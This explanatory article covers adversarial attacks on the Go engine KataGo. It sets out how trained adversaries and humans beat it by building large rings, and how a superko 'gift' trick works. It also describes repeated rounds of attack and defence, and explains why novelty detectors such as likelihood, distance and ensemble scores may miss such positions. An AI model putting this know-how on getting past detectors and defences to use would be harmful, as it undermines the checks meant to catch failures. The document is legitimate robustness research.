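*Move ordering and communities in complex networks describing the game of go* (2014), an earlier study that used patterns of three sizes, treats connections between chains of stones as a global feature. It calls such features crucial to the game but counts only local ones.

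Nobody appears to have published a count of this kind for the adversary's games. Making one would not be difficult, because Wang and colleagues have put many of the game records online and anyone can generate normal games by letting KataGo play itself. A useful comparison would match positions by move number and count the windows around the ring separately from those on the rest of the board. If the argument above is right, the rest of the board should look clearly abnormal, and the area around the ring much less so.

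## Why does the network misjudge a group that closes on itself?

Nobody appears to have traced the error through KataGo's network step by step. The best-known explanation comes from David Wu, who thinks the network adds up a group's liberties in a way that is right for almost every group in ordinary games but wrong for large rings. Wu explained this in a comment under the forum post that teaches humans the attack, and said he was more than 70% confident in the general picture.

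### Adding up liberties along a group

Most of KataGo's network moves information one point per layer, so a long group's liberties can't all reach one place at once. Wu expects the network to pass running totals along the group. For example, if a value stored at one stone records three liberties on the part of the group to its east, and that stone has one liberty of its own, the next layer can store a total of four at the stone to its west. Other values carry totals in the other directions. Each layer has its own weights, so training has to find every one of these steps separately, through small adjustments that each reduce the prediction error a little, and this favours simple procedures.

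Wu compares two rules that the network could have learned. One is the definition of liberties, which we can call the set rule. It collects all the empty points next to the group and counts them. If E(*s*) is the set of empty points next to stone *s*, then

L(G) = the number of points in the union of E(*s*) over all stones *s* in the group G

A point that touches several stones of the group is in the union only once.

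The other, which we can call the walking rule, starts at any stone and adds up what it finds in every direction. If e(*s*) is the number of empty points next to *s*, the total is

T(*s*) = e(*s*) + the sum of R(*t*, *s*) over every stone *t* of the group next to *s*

R(*t*, *s*) = e(*t*) + the sum of R(*u*, *t*) over every stone *u* of the group next to *t*, except *s*

Here R(*t*, *s*) is the count the walk gets by continuing through *t*, away from *s*. The walk never steps straight back, but it keeps no record of the stones it has passed. Wu adds a local correction for empty points that touch the group from more than one side. For example, three stones in an L shape on an open board have 2, 3 and 3 empty neighbours, a total of 8. The point inside the bend touches two of the stones, so the correction subtracts 1 to give the correct total of 7.

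If a group branches but never closes, there is only one route between any two stones, so the walk reaches each stone once and the walking rule agrees with the set rule. On a ring, the walk never reaches an end, so it goes round again and recounts the same liberties. Programmers make this mistake when they write code to explore linked points and forget to list the ones already visited. Such a list would turn the walking rule into the set rule, but the network would have to store where each part of a total came from, which takes more capacity and is harder to learn.

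If the opponent has filled all but four liberties of the 28-stone ring from the earlier example boards, and each remaining liberty touches only one stone of the ring, the true count is 4. A walk that goes twice round the ring clockwise counts each liberty twice, giving 8. Two anticlockwise laps add another 8. The total is 16, or 17 if the starting stone has a liberty, because the walk also counts that liberty once at the start.

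If an enemy stone replaces one of the 24 stones that have no liberty, the walk stops at the break in both directions and finds 4 liberties, wherever it starts.

An overcount like this would matter in a capturing race. If the enemy stones inside have six liberties and the two groups share none, a ring with four liberties loses the race even if its owner moves first. A ring with sixteen would win easily, so its owner could safely play elsewhere, as KataGo does.

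Two laps of this ring take 56 steps. The strongest 2022 KataGo network has 40 blocks with two convolutional layers each, which is enough layers for both laps. The overcount would start long before step 56, as soon as the two walks meet on the far side of the ring.

This account is idealised. Real networks work with approximate values, treat different layers differently, and may track eyes or general safety as well as liberties. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu calls his description an oversimplification and says that networks of this type learn "one wrong algorithm or another" for judging whether a group is safe. The example shows the direction of the error but not its exact size. An easy test is to vary the length of the ring. If the network really counts this way, the overcount should shrink as the ring grows, because the same number of layers covers fewer laps of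 a longer ring.

### Why ordinary games barely separate the two rules

Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common in Go, and Wu doesn't expect them to cause trouble. A few layers are enough to cover the whole shape, the training games contain huge numbers of these loops, and the network needs to recognise them to tell whether a group has two eyes.

Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. In professional play, a notable case comes up every few years and usually makes the Go news. If Wu's limit also holds for self-play, fewer than 57,000 of KataGo's 57 million games contained one. He thinks the real figure was much lower, partly because once a few tenths of a percent of the network's training games started from such positions, its evaluations of rings began to change a lot within two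 months.

Even when a large ring does appear, the walking rule often gives the right answer by luck. Sometimes the ring has plenty of liberties, and sometimes its shape keeps it alive. A false eye normally fails because the opponent can capture the stones on one side of it separately. But if the group is a ring that runs through two false eyes, the stones on both sides of each eye are also connected the other way around the ring, so the opponent can't capture either part separately. Both eyes then work like real ones, and the group lives. Go players call this a two-headed dragon. An engine that overrates rings will judge this one correctly, so it won't learn from the game that it overrates them.

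According to Wu, engines were known to have trouble with these shapes a few years before anyone trained an adversary to aim for them. He had tested the networks of ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo (another independent reproduction of AlphaZero's methods) by hand on particular positions, and all three badly misjudged rings.

### Is the ring to blame, or the stones inside it?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the post Wu was commenting on, gives a reason to doubt that the walking rule fully explains the error. KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties, and sometimes enemy stones, inside it. If those liberties caused the misjudgment, KataGo should get these problems wrong too.

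Wu replies that this supports his view: KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the ring must be what matters. He also edited many of the positions that KataGo misjudges, and the misjudgement went away when he broke the ring but left the inner stones surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside.

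Breaking a ring without letting the inner stones out sounds impossible, but a crosscut does it. Here is a short stretch of a black ring, with the outside above it and the inside below:

```
Ring closed        Ring broken

O X X X            O O X X
X X O O            X X O O
```

The two positions differ only in the second stone of the top row. On the right, the two black pieces touch only diagonally, so the ring is open there. The white stones inside also touch those outside only diagonally, so they still can't escape. The black stones remain a single group, connected around the rest of the ring.

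Wu's edits are good evidence that the closed ring triggers the error, but much weaker evidence for any particular mechanism. Any procedure that works along branches and breaks down on loops would give the same results, whether it counts liberties, counts eyes or does something with no simple name.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues used similar edits to look for the error in the network's internal values. They built minimal pairs of boards, one with a closed ring and the other with a broken one.

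One pair of boards was made by hand, with a simple position and few possible moves. Swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones closes or breaks the ring without changing the score, the best next moves, or any group's liberties or status. Another pair comes from a game a team member played against KataGo, where recolouring one stone changes the score by at most a point. The ring cannot be saved on any of the four boards, yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluate the closed and the broken ring very differently. The correct verdict is the same for both boards of a pair, so at least one of the two evaluations must be badly wrong.

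Another pair of positions is based on a game against the adversary, but this time the ring is alive and KataGo is winning. The two positions differ by one stone, moved one point, so that the ring is complete in one and open in the other.

Each layer of this network has 256 channels, each a 19-by-19 grid with one value for each point of the board. Wang and colleagues ran the network without search on both boards of each pair and subtracted one set of values from the other. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels stood out, with differences across the whole board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly when the ring was alive. They also stood out when the position was kept fixed and this network was compared with a later version that had trained on some ring positions.

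As a control, they took a position with an almost complete ring that was already broken and changed the latest move without affecting the ring or the state of the game. The two channels that had stood out most, M4 and K15, showed nothing unusual, so these channels don't react to just any small change to the board.

Wang and colleagues warn that the error may begin before layer 26. The network trained on ring positions differed little from the older one up to about layer 11. The difference became pronounced from around layer 16 and was especially large at layers 21 and 22. Earlier layers may therefore make the error, which then shows most clearly in the channels at layer 26.

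The channels' activity supports the same conclusion. A running total of liberties should change along the ring, where the stones are. These channels change across the whole board, and their sign depends on whose turn it is, which looks more like an estimate of who is ahead. The control pair can't rule this out, because its change doesn't affect the state of the game, so an estimate of who is ahead wouldn't be expected to change either. A stricter control would be a pair of positions without a ring in which one stone greatly changes the network's evaluation. If M4 and K15 responded there too, they would not be ring channels, and a check that used them to detect rings would also react to ordinary swings in the game.

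The internal evidence is therefore consistent with the walking rule but doesn't show that the network uses it. In a comment on the forum post, Haoxing Du, who had studied the internals of Leela Zero's network, said that one group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting and had made little progress.

Wang and colleagues think the network probably treats a ring with one stone missing as a ring. Their example is the game that Pelrine analysed, in which KataGo misjudged the position at move 189 although its ring was still incomplete. This conflicts with the simplest form of the rule, because an incomplete ring has two ends, so the walk should stop there and count correctly. Perhaps the network treats two ends as joined when their owner can easily connect them, as Go players do when they judge a position at a glance. The rule could then still hold, but the network would be judging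 which stones are likely to end up connected, and only a secure break, such as a crosscut, would remove the error.

The walking rule also doesn't cover every liberty mistake KataGo makes. The adversary's earlier method, which worked only against KataGo without search, mostly captured large groups that weren't rings, so the network seems to misjudge liberties on big, complicated groups in general.

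### Networks that don't rely on convolution

If the error comes from passing totals between neighbouring points, a network that connects distant points directly might avoid it. When Wu was asked about this, nobody he knew had tried it in Go, and he said he had no idea whether it would help.

Tseng and colleagues ran the experiment with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. They divided the board into patches of two by two points. In each layer, every patch can draw on the values of every other patch, however far away, using weights that the network computes from the position itself. They replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with sixteen of these layers and kept the input features and output layers the same.

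The new network learned only from games it played against itself, so it couldn't pick up the error from KataGo's games. Its training took the equivalent of 563 V100 days, a small fraction of KataGo's. *Vision transformer*, the project's web page on this engine, rates it level with the strongest professionals at 32,768 visits per move. The engine won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, it went wrong early in the "flying dagger", a complicated corner sequence and a known weak spot of Go engines. KataGo avoids this weakness because its training includes positions chosen to fix it.

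Without further training, the original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. As with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, even a few wins are significant because the adversary is such a weak player. After Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 2,048.

Retuning took 409 V100 days, almost three quarters of the compute used to train the transformer. But Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with the method he had used on the other engines. The transformer even misjudges rings on 11-by-11 boards.

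Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause of the weakness, although they leave open that a much deeper transformer might not have it. The experiment shows that an engine without a convolutional network can have the weakness, but convolution may still contribute to KataGo's, since two designs can fail on the same positions for different reasons.

A transformer could plausibly also learn something like the walking rule. Whether two distant stones belong to the same group depends on all the stones between them, so attending directly from one to the other doesn't settle it. The network still has to combine many local links over several layers, and the incentive to learn a shortcut that works on branching groups is as strong as before.

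A mixed design did better, although on a much easier test. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024; David Wu was not involved) compared two ten-block networks, one with only convolutional blocks and the other with three of the ten replaced by transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human amateurs on the Go server Tygem. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions with rings, taken from the games that Wang and colleagues published. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the hybrid lost 24%. The hybrid lost less often from every position.

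Wu and colleagues also trained both networks to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. In the ring positions, the average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Predicting 0, or "undecided", for every point would give an error of at most 1. So the convolutional network was confidently wrong about these boards, and the hybrid did better but was still, on average, no more accurate than predicting 0 everywhere.

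A test on ladders gives a clearer sign that the hybrid carries more long-range information. A ladder is a chase in which one side keeps threatening to capture a group as it zigzags across the board, and a single distant stone can decide whether the group escapes. Wu and colleagues froze both networks and trained only a small extra output to predict the outcome of the ladder, using equal numbers of escapes and captures. The convolutional network was right 59% of the time and the hybrid 80%.

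| Network | Learned from | Opponent | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, convolutional | Self-play | Original adversary, 4,096 victim visits | 97.3% |
| Transformer | Self-play | Original adversary, 512 victim visits | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Self-play | Retuned adversary, 65,536 victim visits | 78% |
| Small convolutional network | Human games | Original adversary, from ring positions | 70% |
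| Small hybrid | Human games | Original adversary, from ring positions | 24% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, partly because nobody retuned the adversary against the hybrid. The transformer also looked nearly safe until Tseng and colleagues retuned the adversary against it.

### What self-play might contribute

With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining candidate, because an engine that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore.

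The shared judgement may do more harm than the lack of exploration. When a vulnerable ring turns up in self-play, the player who could capture it uses the same network as the player who owns it, so both overrate the ring. Capturing it would take a long series of quiet moves that the network rates as pointless. If neither side tries, the ring survives to the end of the game, and the result confirms the wrong evaluation. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it would make useful examples even rarer than Wu's estimate suggests.

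The small convolutional network in the hybrid experiment is evidence against blaming self-play alone. It learned only from human games, yet it lost 70% of its games from the ring positions. Humans don't share the engines' blind spot, so the players in those training games presumably treated weak rings sensibly when they appeared, but there can't have been many. The evidence is only moderate, because the network was small and the positions came from the adversary's own games, so some of its losses may reflect ordinary weakness at Go. Still, the result fits Wu's argument, which doesn't depend on the type of network, that large rings are too rare in both human and self-play games for the harder rule to be worth learning.

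These explanations can also work together. A commenter in the same discussion imagined a network that can't represent rings in general and trains against an opponent that exploits them. The network loses to rings in the top left corner and learns to guard against them there. The opponent switches to the top right, and the network learns to guard against rings there but forgets what it learned about the top left. It can't avoid the problem by never surrounding anything, because nobody wins at Go that way, so this cycle could continue indefinitely. If Wu is right that scarcity is the main problem, enough examples should eventually teach the network a rule that works everywhere.

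## Does the weakness go away once such positions are in the training data?

If KataGo misjudges large rings only because they are rare in its training data, adding more of them should fix the problem. David Wu has been testing this since December 2022. In the thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he called it a "very early experiment" to see whether a tiny share of such positions in the training data would force the network to learn them.

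### Starting games in the middle of the attack

Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions that copy the adversary's strategy, with the attack already under way. KataGo then played both sides to the end as usual. Later Wu added other ring positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Starting games late in the attack probably matters as much as the extra rings, because the players might never try the capture in ordinary self-play. If a game starts only a few moves before the capture, the search can find it, and the result contradicts the network's evaluation.

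Two months in, Wu wrote under the forum post first titled *Go has been un-solved* that the network was still getting better at judging rings with every new version and showed no sign of levelling off. Some kinds of ring fight seemed harder to learn than others.

Training on such positions largely removed KataGo's weakness to the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project website of Wang and colleagues, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against that adversary without search. The 2022 network had lost all of its games without search.

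### The adversary adapts

Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the May 2023 network. After another 168 million steps, it won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits (47%) and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits (17.5%). It still won by capturing rings, but the rings were now at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

Tseng and colleagues did the same with later networks. They trained one adversary against a series of KataGo versions released between August and December 2023, and it won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary's games to the starting positions. The adversary then won only 3% of its games against a May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues retuned it against that network, and the new version won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its rings were bigger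 and more elongated.

| KataGo network | Time since seeding began | Retuning (V100 days) | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Seeding helped, since the original adversary won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. But the retuned adversaries' win rates rose over time. The three networks differ in size and design, and the retuning followed a different schedule each time, so the rise doesn't show that seeding made KataGo worse at handling rings. It does suggest that the adversary wasn't running out of weaknesses to exploit.

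The last retuning also used the least compute, at 293 V100 days, less than 1% of the 41,511 that went into the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues stopped it while the win rate was still rising, because games against a deeply searching KataGo had come to need a lot of compute.

KataGo was already vulnerable to the bigger rings before the February 2024 positions, so those positions did not create the weakness. The adversary retuned against the May 2024 network also beats older networks. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, it won 35% of its games, compared with 27% for the adversary that had trained against that network. The earlier adversary had settled on a different attack.

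Pelrine also had to adapt when he copied the two adversaries by hand against the December 2023 network. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project website, describes his games. Copying the first adversary took him more than 20 attempts, with KataGo at 512 visits. In several failed games he set up the whole trap and KataGo avoided it just in time. He finally won by threatening to cut off a string of stones attached to the ring, a large and natural capture that led KataGo to overlook the ring's last liberties. With the second adversary's bigger ring, he won on his third attempt, even though KataGo had 4,096 visits.

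### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu couldn't devote much of KataGo's training to rings without risking its general strength. Tseng and colleagues cared more about fixing the weakness and devoted a far larger share of training to it. They started with the 2022 network and the original adversary and repeated two steps nine times. First, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the current adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that adversary levelled off. Then they froze the new KataGo and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most of its games at some level of search or the compute budget ran out.

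KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary, winning more than 95% of its games with 256 visits per move. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary plays terrible Go apart from its one trick. In the first round the win rate levelled off after 14 V100 days, and KataGo still didn't win consistently after another 47. In the ninth round it won about 97% of its games with 300 visits. With 8 visits it won 49% at first and 74% by the end. So even for a trap that made up almost a fifth of its training games, the network remained unreliable on its own and depended on search to make up the difference.

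With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo generally beat every earlier adversary, so the network did not keep learning one defense while forgetting another, as one might have worried. Games from all the earlier rounds stayed in its training data. Each version lost to the next adversary because that adversary did something new.

After the ninth defence, Tseng and colleagues retuned the adversary one last time. It won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 V100 days and the defences 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

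The adversaries differed mostly in what they put inside the ring:

- In round 1 the inner group was small and alive, and the adversary coaxed KataGo into giving its ring an eye.
- In round 2 the inner group was very large.
- In rounds 4 to 6 the adversary staked out its own territory, then let KataGo invade it and cut off a few stones at the edge, which became the inner group.
- In rounds 7 and 8 the inner group usually contained one to three kos.
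- In round 9 it was a diamond of four stones around an empty point, which KataGo surrounded with a square.

To a human these are all the same problem, solved by capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties. Tseng and colleagues think a person who knew how to beat one of these adversaries would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

They also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. One started from an early snapshot of the original adversary, taken before it discovered rings. It still learned the ring attack that uses bamboo joints, and won 81% of its games against the final network at 512 visits. The other, which begins by passing, won 91%. At 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%, and further training didn't help. *Iterated adversarial training*, the website's page on these games, points out that a default setting stops KataGo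 from passing in reply to an early pass, which would win the game when it plays White. Changing the setting defeats the passing adversary, though more training would probably have produced a different one.

The nine rounds of training therefore made KataGo harder to beat with a low-compute attack when it searches a lot, but also weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network that Tseng and colleagues started from won 66% of its games against the final network.

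### An attack without a ring

The seeded networks can also be beaten without a ring. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from the early snapshot, this time against the December 2023 network. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give up two stones for nothing.

The trick depends on superko, a rule that forbids moves that recreate an earlier whole-board position. Here is an example in the bottom left corner, where X is the adversary and O is KataGo. X's stones continue up the board and have one eye there, so they need a second one to live.

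```
Before the gift    After the gift    After the capture

X X O O            X X O O           X X O O
. O . O            O O . O           . . X O
```

In the first position, X can't make an eye in the corner if O answers correctly. O then adds an unnecessary stone in the corner, and X captures both O stones by playing on the third point of the bottom row. O could normally take back the X stone by playing on the second point, but that would recreate the first position, so superko forbids it. On its next turn, X plays on the second point and the corner becomes its second eye, so the dead group is now alive.

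In one of the sample games in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones on move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept doing so. On move 344 the offer brought a dead group back to life. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but on move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side and lost by 10.5 points.

Tseng and colleagues find the gift strange because it would gain KataGo nothing even without superko. KataGo also trained with superko rules, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves they forbid. Wu looked at the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule does. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from ordinary games, where shapes like this one come up fairly often and superko almost never matters.

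Whether X gets an eye depends on the order of the moves. If O had played the corner stone first and the stone next to it second, the board after the gift would look the same, but capturing the X stone would create a new position, so it would be legal and X would get no eye. The stones alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart. Unlike rings, this shape is common, and its familiarity may be what misleads the network.

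The gift attack is easier to fix than the ring attack. The blunder plays out within two or three moves, so more search finds it. Pelrine managed to copy the attack only against KataGo without search, and several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. After Wu added positions from this adversary to the training data too, the adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% against the December 2023 network to 0% in 200 games against the May 2024 one. Nobody appears to have retuned the adversary since, so it isn't clear whether the gift has as many variants as the ring.

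### A missing concept or too many cases?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go engines "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". Adversarial training gave KataGo many games in which the ring decided the result, but slightly changed versions of the trap still worked. Changes such as a different inner group would not fool someone who had the concept of a ring.

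Wu puts more weight on how many different ring fights there are. The ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye, two false eyes that work as real ones, or no eye. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may also be racing against a group outside it, and there may be kos or another ring inside it. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and professionals still find some of them difficult after a lifetime of study. But self-play explores ordinary races reasonably well, and what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. An adversary finds one or two of the remaining mistakes, more or less by accident, and has no incentive to find others once it is winning.

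As a rough calculation, ten questions with three possible answers each give 3^10 = 59,049 kinds of ring fight, even without counting liberties. KataGo's training website recorded 132,971 new self-play games in one week of 2026. If 0.3% of them started from seeded positions, that would be about 400 games a week, and playing one game of each kind would take almost three years.

It also explains how a network can judge nearly all rings correctly and still lose most of its games to an adversary. If the network judged 99% of those 59,049 kinds correctly, it would misjudge about 590, and the adversary needs only one that it can set up reliably.

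Both explanations fit the results so far, because both predict that a new variant will often work. "Fail to represent" is probably too strong, though. The original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to drop sharply. When Wu added positions from a second adversary's games, that adversary's win rate fell faster, possibly because the network could build on what it had already learned about rings. Training on ring positions also changed the channels that Wang and colleagues had linked to rings. So the seeded networks have learned something about rings, but it covers fewer cases than the human concept does.

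The number of cases can't be the whole explanation, though. Nearly every ordinary capturing race is also new if described in enough detail, yet KataGo handles most of them well. What it learns from some ordinary races evidently helps it with others. What it learns from one ring seems to help much less with the next. Wu's list of variants doesn't explain why, but his theory that the network counts liberties by a rule that fails on loops might. If the basic rule is wrong for rings, training could be adding a correction for each kind of ring without ever replacing the rule. Nobody has tested this.

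The two explanations suggest different remedies, and Tseng and colleagues propose both. One is to train the engine against a large enough collection of attacks, which might eventually cover every possible one. Defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, but finding new attacks would first have to take much less than it does now. The other is a training method that lets the engine generalise from a few attacks, which no existing method for Go does.

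### The state of the weakness in late 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved because there is a "combinatorial explosion" of cases, and with a large enough ring, some specific combination will still fool the network. The interview is undated, but the interviewer says the attack research came out "a year or two ago", which could date it anywhere from 2024 to 2026, depending on whether he meant the first paper or the later work on defences.

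Wu gives no figures. The most recent published attack on KataGo's main series targeted the May 2024 network. KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that same month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it because their software would have needed substantial changes. Self-play has continued since then, and the networks have become even stronger.

KataGo also released networks based on transformers in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, switched to them within about a week. Its announcement, *Transformers are here*, reports stronger analysis at the same speed and "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but doesn't mention rings. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether these networks misjudge rings. The vulnerable transformer that Tseng and colleagues built is a poor guide to the new networks, because it was much weaker than KataGo and had never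 trained on seeded positions.

Ke Jie's livestream remark in August 2026 suggests that the weakness is still there in some form, though it is much weaker evidence than a series of games against a known network. If the new transformers learned from KataGo's seeded games, the original adversary would almost certainly lose to them. An adversary retuned against them would probably still find a ring that works, as has happened in every published test of this kind, but nobody knows how much compute it would need.

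## How do novelty measures work, and what can they miss?

New kinds of ring keep beating KataGo, so it would be useful to know when a position is so unfamiliar that the engine's estimate deserves less trust. Novelty measures are meant to identify such positions. Each one turns an input into a description and scores it by comparing it with descriptions of the training data. Inputs that score above some threshold count as novel.

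Nobody appears to have published a novelty score for the adversary's Go positions, so the view that novelty measures would miss the rings is an inference from how they work and from their failures on photographs and simulated machines.

Researchers usually compare these measures by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect measure gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

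### Four kinds of score

A generative model assigns a probability to a whole input. For Go, it could go through the 361 points of the board in a fixed order and predict from the earlier points whether the next one is black, white or empty. The probability of the board *x* is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x₃₆₁ | x₁, …, x₃₆₀)

This method trains a second network to assign the highest possible probability to a large sample of self-play positions. The novelty score of a new board x is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the network assigns to the board's raw stones. Scoring each position takes at least one run of the network.

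Distance measures use values that the engine's own network computes anyway. Let *z* be the list of values in one layer, μ its average over the training positions, and Σ the matrix that records how much the values vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

For a single value, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. For many values it also accounts for correlations, so if two values normally rise together, a position where one rises and the other falls gets a large distance. *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision* (2019) describes a simpler score, the distance to the nearest stored training example:

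n(z) = minᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖

Both scores are quick to compute once the reference data are ready, but preparing the data is hard for a Go network. A layer of the strongest 2022 KataGo network holds 256 channels of 361 values, or 92,416 values, and Σ would have about 8.5 billion entries. Averaging each channel over the board reduces the layer to 256 values and Σ to 65,536 entries. Even then, storing those 256 values for every position from KataGo's 57 million self-play games would take about 15 terabytes, so a nearest-neighbour measure would have to use a sample. A small sample might contain no rings, and rings that the engine had trained on would then look new.

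Random network distillation uses two extra networks. One, *f*, keeps the random weights it started with. The other, *g*, learns to reproduce the outputs of *f* on the training positions. The score is the remaining error:

‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

*g* is expected to copy *f* well only on inputs like those it was trained on. Both networks can be small, so scoring raw boards takes little compute, but small networks may respond mainly to local patterns. In the extreme case, *f* and *g* would each add up a value for every three-by-three window. Boards A and B from earlier, one with a closed ring and one without, would get exactly the same score.

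An ensemble is a set of *M* networks that learn the same task separately. If yₘ is the prediction of network *m* and ȳ is the average prediction, their disagreement is

(1/M) Σₘ ‖yₘ − ȳ‖²

For Go, the prediction could be the chance of winning or the owner of each point. This measure takes by far the most computation to build from scratch, because it multiplies the computation for both training and playing by *M*. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, cite the computation needed to run several networks as a reason to look for methods that need only one.

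An ensemble also can't reveal an error that all its members share. If every network in it estimates a 99% chance of winning, their disagreement is zero. ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo were trained separately, yet Wu found that all three badly misjudged the ring positions he tried. But the original adversary rarely beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo without retraining, so the engines don't all misjudge the same positions, and an ensemble might detect some of the rings.

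### A study in which novelty tracked the attack

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots in a similar way in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), three years before the attack on KataGo. The victims had learned two-player games, such as a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling, by playing against older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for less than 3% as many steps as the victim had trained.

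In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stands up but collapses into a contorted heap, and the runner usually falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of these games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the adversary's position with a fixed, typical value, the runner won 99% of the time. So the adversary was winning by influencing what the runner observed.

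They then measured how unusual these games were for the victim's network. They recorded the 128 values in its two hidden layers over 20,000 time steps against each opponent and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the values from games against one normal opponent:

p(z) = Σₖ wₖ · N(z; μₖ, Σₖ), with k running from 1 to 20

Each N is a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and spread, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. With one component, −log p(z) is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so using several components gives a more flexible version of that measure.

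The adversary produced the least probable values of any opponent. Values from other normal opponents were nearly as probable as held-out data from the opponent used for fitting, except in sumo between humanoid robots, where two normal opponents were rated as unlikely as one that moved at random. The random opponent's values were only slightly more probable than the adversary's, yet it won less than 1% of its games in sumo and in the runner game. (In the penalty shootout, random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50%.) The score therefore separated the adversary from most normal opponents but barely distinguished dangerous opponents from harmless ones.

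A similar test on KataGo would probably flag many of the adversary's games because the adversary plays oddly elsewhere on the board. It is less clear that the test would respond to the ring, because KataGo builds the ring itself, whereas the robot adversary confuses its victim with its own strange posture.

### Local detail can dominate a likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks. They then tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of the kind it had trained on, when it should have rated them as improbable.

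A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles needed an average of 2.389 bits per value for images of house numbers and 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 photographs. Fewer bits mean that the model assigns an image a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits per image on average, when they should have needed more. Three types of generative model had the same problem. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

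Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined one of these types, the normalizing flow, in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. A normalizing flow turns an image into random noise through a series of reversible steps, so the image's exact likelihood can be calculated. At each step, the flow predicts some of the pixels from the others, and the likelihood is high when these predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the flow can predict a hidden pixel from the ones around it, whatever the picture shows. A flow trained on pictures of clothing could fill in missing pixels of handwritten digits, although its training data contained no digits. Images with large, smooth patches are especially easy to predict, which helps explain why house numbers score so well.

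The flows could tell the collections apart when training explicitly rewarded them for it. Kirichenko and colleagues also got better results by running each image through a separate network that had learned to recognise objects, then training the flow on the 1,792 values this network produced. Flows trained this way on house numbers or on celebrity faces had an AUROC close to 1 on the other collections, but a flow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.73 against house numbers.

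A wall of stones on a Go board is like a smooth patch in an image, because once the wall has run for five points, its next stone is often easy to guess. A model that relies on nearby points might therefore rate a long, regular ring as more probable than a complicated fight without a ring.

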